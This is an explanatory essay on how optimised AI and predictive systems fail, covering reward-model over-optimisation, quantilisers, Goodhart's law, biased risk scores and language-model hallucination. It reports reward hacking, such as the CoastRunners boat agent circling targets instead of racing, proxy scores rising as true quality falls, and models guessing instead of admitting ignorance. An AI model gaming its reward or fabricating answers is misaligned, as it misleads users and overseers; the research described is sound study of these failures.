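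At β = 1, each point multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7, so the dangerous answer's seven-point lead over the vague one multiplies its relative weight by nearly 1,100. The dangerous answer's probability rises to 24.3%. The four safe answers add 2.09 to the average and the dangerous one subtracts 4.87, so the average is −2.78. The highest average that any β can give here is about 1.88, because any β low enough to favour the excellent answer favours the dangerous one even more.

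*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked. As n grows, the distribution of its outputs approaches the one that is optimal under the drift penalty, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

**Quantilisers**, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rank outputs by score and sample from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.05, the top 5% consists of the dangerous answer (0.1%) and the excellent one (4.9%). The quantiliser therefore gives the excellent answer 98% of the time and the dangerous one 2% of the time, for an average of 0.98×4 − 0.02×20 = 3.52.

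A quantiliser is guaranteed to make no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it can multiply the expected value of any non-negative loss by at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of q = 0.1, for which the expected loss is at most ten times that of the base distribution. In the painkiller example, if the loss is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value, it is 28 for the dangerous answer and zero for the rest. The expected loss is 0.028 under sampling and 0.56 under the quantiliser, exactly 20 times as much, which is the most the guarantee allows.

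| Method | Chance of dangerous answer | Average proxy score | Average true value | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.1% | 1.75 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Drift penalty, β = 3 | 0.8% | 2.09 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| Drift penalty, β = 1 | 24.3% | 4.03 | −2.78 | 1.53 |
| Best of 18 | 1.8% | 3.66 | 3.16 | 1.80 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.05 | 2.0% | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.00 |
| Maximising | 100% | 8 | −20 | 6.91 |

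The quantiliser and reward training at β = 1 get nearly the same proxy scores. Their KL divergences from the base distribution are a misleading comparison, because the quantiliser's is about twice as large even though reward training makes one rare answer 243 times more likely. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay modest despite such an increase. The quantiliser limits the increase to a factor of 20 for every answer, and best-of-18 limits it to a factor of 18.

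These results depend on the numbers chosen. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser's average falls to 1.60, below plain sampling. If the dangerous answer had a base probability of 1%, taken from the excellent answer's share, the average at q = 0.05 would be −0.8. A quantiliser is only as safe as its base distribution, and MIRI adds that it does badly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a quantiliser can make an action up to ten times more likely at each choice, so over ten choices it could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times more likely.

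Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found another condition: the guarantee is useful if there is a limit to how far the proxy can understate true performance. Without such a limit, imitating the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. Carey also tested approximate quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human play as the base distribution. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. How to train a quantiliser properly is still an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

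### Goodhart's law

The painkiller example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Under plain sampling, the proxy is exactly right 99.9% of the time, and it becomes a bad measure only because maximising the score picks out the rare case where it is wrong.

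Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the top scorer tends to be overrated. Choosing basketball players by height alone is an example. If the painkiller scores contained random errors, the winning answer would on average be worse than its score suggested. This is the easiest variant to correct, because someone who knows the size of the errors can discount high scores accordingly.
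- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. This is the main problem in the painkiller example, and it is hard to anticipate because ordinary answers give no sign of it.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Careful answers may tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it careful.
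- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims games the proxy, such as a seller who learns what the reward model scores highly and plants text to match.

The variants need different remedies. More accurate scoring helps with random errors, and limiting selection helps with extremes. Neither does much about a seller who adapts to each new scoring rule.

### Over-optimisation in real reward models

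Real models have too many possible answers to list in a table, so researchers measure the effect by experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against proxy reward models, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true score as well as the proxy score. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, and the gap between the two scores widened.

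For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The whole gain is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times that value, or once the divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

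Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. They also found that larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the curve above fitted their results with half the error of a simple quadratic in the divergence. The researchers measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, which are also a proxy. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

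*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, it found that the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. How much optimisation a proxy can withstand therefore depends partly on the number of human comparisons used to train it, which developers can increase at a cost.

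Theory suggests that the distribution of the proxy's errors matters as well as their size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a proxy as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the law becomes strong, meaning that among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a worse result.

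*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that drift penalties can fail when errors in the proxy score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then have a one-in-a-million chance. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score, for a divergence from the base model of only about 0.08. Raising the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least about 10, for a divergence of about 0.0002. A model could therefore earn an enormous proxy score while staying almost identical to the base model on average, and be no more useful. This doesn't work with normally distributed errors, because raising the chance of a 1,000-standard-deviation error to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000.

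Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by sampling tens of thousands of texts and searching for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best input they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03.

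That evidence covers small, older reward models, and the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. They suggest a bounded reward as one safeguard. In the painkiller example, capping the proxy score at 4 would raise the average true value at β = 1 from −2.78 to 2.62. But a cap of 8 would change nothing, so whoever sets the cap has to know roughly where the scores stop being reliable.

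## How systems with a fixed objective fail

In the painkiller example, the proxy was accurate for nearly every answer and failed at one extreme. Systems that score people for hospitals, courts and employers often fail on typical cases. Usually the system computes exactly what its developers specified, and the failures come from what they specified, where an organisation uses the system, or how people respond to it.

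### A poor stand-in for the goal

Many US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial risk scores to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for this help if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

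The score doesn't use race. Its developers trained it to predict a patient's medical costs over the next year, and Black and White patients with similar scores go on to have similar costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understates how ill Black patients are, and making it more accurate wouldn't fix this.

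To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model might not reach 46.5%, because the swap used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained their own models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

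### A model far from its training data

Judges in more than 40 US jurisdictions receive a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Its developers used nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions to make a tool they hoped would work anywhere. In their data, 7% of released defendants with the highest violence score were rearrested for a violent crime. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared this with court data from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. There, fewer than 1% of the released defendants the PSA had flagged for violence faced new violent charges.

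This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is used on. The flag was still somewhat informative in Cook County, where the rate was about 1% with it and 0.5% without it. But judges seem to have treated it as a sign of serious danger. More than half of the defendants in the high-risk group stayed in jail until their cases ended.

The size of the gap is disputed. Reason describes a Chicago Tribune investigation which found that the chief judge's report left out hundreds of violent charges. A Loyola University Chicago study, summarised in the MacArthur Foundation's *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity*, found that 3% of all released defendants had new violent cases. If flagged defendants reoffend at least that often, the gap is closer to twofold than tenfold. The comparison also depends on the proportion of defendants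 each court releases. New Jersey releases 96% and reports violent rearrests for 14% of its highest-risk group, while Kentucky releases 69% and reports 3%.

A court can correct a wrong risk level by recalibrating the score on local cases if it collects the data, but The Appeal notes that many courts don't. Local conditions can also change. Text-message reminders have cut missed court dates by as much as 25%, so a score based on older cases will overstate the risk of a missed date in a court that has started sending reminders.

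### Outcomes that are hard to predict

Epic claimed that the first version of its sepsis model had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

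Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 33% of them, or about 840. It also raised alerts in 17% of the other 35,900 stays, or about 6,100 false alarms. So only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, even though the model correctly raised no alert for most patients.

This case isn't very clean evidence that prediction has limits, which is how *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses it. A member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Part of the gap in reported accuracy therefore comes from a disagreement about the label. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer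 patients, which suggests a distribution shift (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Version 2, which hospitals adjusted using their own data, did much better, so 0.63 was not the best achievable score.

The evidence of limits is stronger for social outcomes. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, could use 137 facts about each defendant. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which a simple formula using two facts did nearly as well, as did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. If the other 135 facts add so little, the missing information is probably not in the defendant's file, partly because some crimes happen on the spur of the moment.

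### Predictions that change what people do

A prediction about a person can affect what happens to that person. Suppose a lender estimates a 10% chance that a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate to cover it. If the larger payments raise the chance to 15%, the lender's records will make the customer look like a bad risk from the start, and a new model trained on those records will repeat the mistake. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence of a similar effect in courts, where setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

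Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses seemingly accurate predictions of low risk that mislead hospitals about which pneumonia patients need care. In one well-known case, a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go without intensive care would withhold the treatment that had kept these patients' risk low.

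People also adapt to a score once they know how it works, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Defendants answering the COMPAS questionnaire are asked whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to teach them a lesson, and they can easily guess which answer is better for their score. People can also adapt without being dishonest. A proposed US score for allocating kidneys, called LYFT, relied on how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive to look after failing kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

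A model is especially easy to game when it relies on superficial patterns. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes tests of a tool that rates job applicants from video. The tool gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

### Aims left out and rules exploited

Something an optimiser's owners care about has no effect on the result unless it appears in the objective or the constraints. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that even listing the options involves a judgement, since it takes for granted who gets to decide and what they could do instead.

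Twitter's feed, for example, ranked posts by engagement, or how likely users were to respond to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a newest-first feed in a preregistered experiment. Engagement ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked, so optimising for engagement did not give them the political content they said they wanted.

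Milli and colleagues also explored a different objective, ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

Sometimes there is no agreed value to put in the formula. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan cites an investigation which found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas with the service. Amazon could have added a constraint on racial disparity, but someone would have had to decide how much disparity was acceptable and how much Amazon should pay to reduce it. Narayanan argues that such decisions belong to democratic politics and that no mathematical definition of fairness can settle them.

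An optimiser can also find options its designers never considered. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

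### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that problems like these undermine a whole class of systems. They coined the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and use the prediction to make a decision about them. COMPAS fits the definition. A program that applies hand-written welfare rules doesn't, because it learns nothing from data. An essay marker trained to copy human grades doesn't fit either, because it doesn't predict a future event.

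They searched 387 sources, including *New York Times* articles about algorithms, machine-learning papers, and data-science competitions with large prizes. They found 47 likely applications and picked eight that were widespread, important to the people affected, and documented well enough to study. The eight systems predict reoffending, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life-insurance risk.

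They then checked each system for seven flaws. Five are described above: poor targets, distribution shift, limits to prediction, gaming, and accurate predictions that don't lead to good decisions. The other two are unequal performance between groups and a lack of ways to contest a decision.

Unequal performance can be unavoidable even when a tool is calibrated, so that its scores mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of the people it flags reoffend, as do 20% of the people it doesn't flag. If 400 people in the first group reoffend, the tool must have flagged 500, including 200 of the 600 who don't reoffend (33%). If 300 people in the second group reoffend, it must have flagged 250, including 100 of the 700 who don't reoffend (14%). People who don't reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are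 in the first group. No calibrated tool can equalise these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

The Dutch benefits scandal shows how much harm can follow when people can't contest a decision. The authorities used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data they couldn't correct. The prime minister and the cabinet eventually resigned.

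Wang, Kapoor and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations. They concluded that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws, and they published 27 questions for developers to answer. Their standard for legitimacy is fairly modest, since it requires only that a system deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

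The evidence is less complete than the result suggests. For 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for life insurance, it is partial or circumstantial, meaning it comes from a related system or from the researchers' reasoning. They blame this largely on companies' secrecy and the lack of published research. These gaps are a good reason to demand evidence from developers, but they don't show that the flaws exist. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the list of flaws came from reading over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems. The researchers also didn't put judges, caseworkers or simple eligibility rules through the same seven tests.

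They do accept exceptions. A travel agency can predict who might want a holiday without raising much concern, and a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The alternatives they suggest include simpler models, eligibility categories, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. The abstract of the journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), no longer calls these systems presumptively illegitimate. It says instead that they fail on their own terms, but it still puts the burden of proof on developers.

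### Statistical rules and expert judgement

Whether a flawed model is worth using depends on what would replace it, which is usually a person's judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical rules with expert judgement in a 1954 book. Recht (2025) reviews the evidence since then in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* and concludes that the rules are rarely worse than the experts and often better.

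One early test used records of 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, and scored each man by the number of factors in his favour. When Burgess's rule labelled a man unlikely to break parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it labelled a man likely to break parole, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The rule classified every man, but the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain".

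Later reviews found the same pattern across many subjects. In one covering 136 comparisons, the mechanical rule was better by about five percentage points or more in 46%, and the expert was better by that much in under 6%. The rest were close. In another, covering 48 comparisons, statistics did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

Recht argues that the method of scoring nearly guarantees this result. Suppose 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. A forecaster gives each one a probability p, and we score the forecast by its squared error, counting 1 for a prisoner who reoffends and 0 for one who doesn't. The average error is

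0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

The average error is lowest at p = 0.3, the group's past rate. A rule that always predicts that rate has an average error of 0.21. To do better, an expert who answers only yes or no would have to be right more than 79% of the time, which is impossible without information that isn't in the record.

Experts do sometimes have such information. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but an observer who knows the professor has just broken a leg will ignore that figure. Meehl accepted this but said someone should still count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted an exception.

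The result holds only when the question has a short list of possible answers, the facts are machine-readable, the future resembles the past, and the average is what matters. Meehl thought expert judgement was indispensable for open-ended questions. Even where the conditions hold, rules go out of date. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years.

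This evidence particularly weakens one of the seven objections, that the models have low accuracy. If reoffending is hard to predict, it is hard for judges too, so a model's low accuracy isn't a reason to prefer a judge. But the comparisons take the outcome as given, so they can't show that rearrest is the right thing to predict, or that jail is the right response to a high risk of it.

### When better prediction helps

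Governments often use predictions to find people who need help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask whether an agency in this position should spend money on a better model or on screening more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom the agency reaches, and compare the two options with the ratio

(gain from screening more people) / (gain from better predictions).

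If the ratio is 2, an agency can justify spending up to twice as much on expanding screening as on improving the model by an equal step. In the study, the ratio was usually above 1 when the model explained a moderate amount of the variation in outcomes and the agency could screen no more people than were in need. Better prediction matters most when the model explains almost none or almost all of that variation.

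They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of social outcomes, but it was still useful. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted over a year, and screening the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk would find 28% of these, nearly three times as many as screening the same number at random. Screening 25% would find 56%, but finding three-quarters would mean screening about 40%. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the complex model.

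So a weak model can be much better than none, and further improvements may not be worth the money. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that selecting someone by mistake does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for detention or a fraud investigation.

Finding the right people also helps only if the agency then does something useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects mixed results from systems in use. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

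MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that Amsterdam had tried to build a fraud-detection system that would avoid the known problems. The system scored welfare applications, without using nationality or gender, to decide which needed investigation. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the revised version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

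The Amsterdam case gives some support for putting the burden of proof on developers, because the city had already corrected its model on past data and only the live trial revealed the new bias. The Georgia State result, however, is hard to reconcile with treating a whole class of systems as illegitimate. The presumption is most convincing when a government imposes a burden on people who cannot opt out, and weakest when an organisation offers help that it would otherwise allocate by guesswork.

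### Flaws of the model and flaws of the decision

One way to separate the two is to ask which of the seven flaws would remain if a person made the same decision without a model.

| Flaw | Would it remain if a person decided? |
|---|---|
| Accurate prediction, poor decision | Yes; a correct forecast by a judge doesn't make jail the right response |
| Poor target | Partly; managers chase poor targets too, but a person can weigh several aims |
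| Distribution shift | Partly; experts misjudge unfamiliar places, but a model can repeat one error in dozens of courts |
| Limits to prediction | Yes, and often to a greater degree |
| Unequal error rates between groups | Yes, if the person's risk estimates are equally accurate for each group |
| No way to contest the decision | Depends on the institution, though a complex model makes reasons harder to give |
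| Gaming | Yes, for any known criteria, though a fixed formula is easier to learn |

Few of the flaws come from the model alone, but a model can make several of them worse by applying one choice to everyone. Replacing the cost target in the hospital score would help patients at every hospital that uses the score. But retraining a model doesn't help someone who needs to appeal a decision, and developers tend to resist appeals because they require staff, an expense that automation was supposed to save.

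A model can improve on judges' bail decisions and still serve a bad policy. Narayanan describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than judges did, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. People considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify anyone who poses such a risk. If so, the better policy is to detain far fewer people, whether judges or algorithms make the predictions.

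The boat circling in its lagoon is an unusual failure because anyone watching can see it. The hospital score also did what its developers specified, but a doctor looking at one patient's score would have seen no sign of the bias. Researchers found it only by comparing scores with health records for thousands of patients. A judge who detains a flagged defendant never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime. The people affected may notice an error immediately, as some of the Dutch parents must have, but each sees only one case, which an official can easily dismiss as an exception.

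## How systems with open-ended outputs fail

A fabricated fact appears in a single output, unlike the bias in the hospital score, and anyone with the right record can catch it. But readers often don't have that record, and the false sentence is usually as fluent as the true ones around it.

### Why language models fabricate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors have ordinary statistical causes, starting in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text.

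Their argument compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Suppose a tester makes a test that is half valid statements and half random, plausible errors. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

(error rate when writing) ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

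Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text the judge would accept and the share of the model's own output it would accept.

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model gives each of those errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them more than a tenth of the time. If the judge instead rejects a tenth of real text and δ is near zero, about a tenth of what the model writes also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that tenth must be errors, because there are few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

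If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data and a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, no date passes the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the error rate of random guessing.

Models do only slightly better on a birthday that appears once in the training data than on one that never appears. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed from the share of observations that occurred exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply the same method to facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which lowers the minimum to about 18% for a perfectly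 calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the data.

Other errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly answered one. Better models can fix this kind of error, but they can't use reasoning to recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as a person's birthday.

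Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain.

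They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, a guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

### Objections to this explanation

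The theorem covers models as they come out of pretraining, so it doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues use this example to reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem does rule out a model that stays calibrated and makes no errors on facts it couldn't learn, but reinforcement learning disturbs calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before that stage and less closely after it.

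The definition of an error is also debatable. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, doesn't consider whether statements are true. In that version, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents the training data came from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which should make fabrication worse.

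Kalai and colleagues' theory is rather crude for open-ended output. It counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so a biography with one wrong date is as bad as one that is invented throughout, as they acknowledge. A discharge summary that leaves out a drug allergy might contain no error by their definition.

The claim about grading is probably the weakest part. It rests on the incentive and the review of benchmarks, not on an experiment in which someone changed the scoring and fabrication fell. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that GPT-5 fabricated significantly less than earlier models, so developers made progress while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. But the incentive is real, and changing a scoring rule takes little effort.

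### How often current models fabricate

Published rates of invented information vary widely with the task. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported in August 2025 that leading models, when given the text of short news articles to summarise, added unsupported details to between 0.8% and 4.9% of their summaries.

Answering from memory is much harder. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks). If the remaining 32.7% of answers were correct, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it tried to answer. Both 12% and 27% are fair descriptions of the result, but a model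 that always said "unsure" would score a perfect zero by the first measure. Mythos Preview also rejected false premises in 80% of questions that contained one. The contents page of the system card lists five tests under "Honesty and hallucinations", including one that measures whether pressure can get the model to assert things it believes to be false.

Newer and more capable models don't reliably fabricate less. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. But *Behold Mythos!* notes that it ranked only 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted ignorance. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score fell slightly, as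 one would expect from a model that guesses more on a test that penalises errors.

Companies also choose how to run their own tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it noted that the reported scores were the highest at any effort setting (Fortune, 2026). This setting controls how much computation the model uses before answering, so a hospital that runs it at a lower setting shouldn't expect the same results. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had carried out its evaluations.

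### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of the consequences of fabrication, because opposing lawyers look up citations and judges put their findings in writing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases from around the world, which passed 500 entries in late 2025. It includes only cases with a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material fabricated by AI. It therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge dealt with without a written ruling. One entry can also cover many false citations. The total depends on how many lawyers use AI and how carefully judges check, so a rising count doesn't show that models are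 getting worse.

Developers of legal benchmarks have started to penalise this error. On Harvey LAB-AA, a model has to find facts across several documents and produce a piece of legal work that meets every requirement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a submission with an invented citation scores zero on the main measure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. By the reasoning of Kalai and colleagues, though, a score of zero isn't quite enough, because a submission that leaves out a required authority also fails. A model that can't find an authority therefore scores no worse by inventing one.

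### Different answers to the same question

A text generator samples its answers, so two clinicians who ask it the same question a minute apart may get different answers. A sepsis score, by contrast, gives the same number every time it receives the same record.

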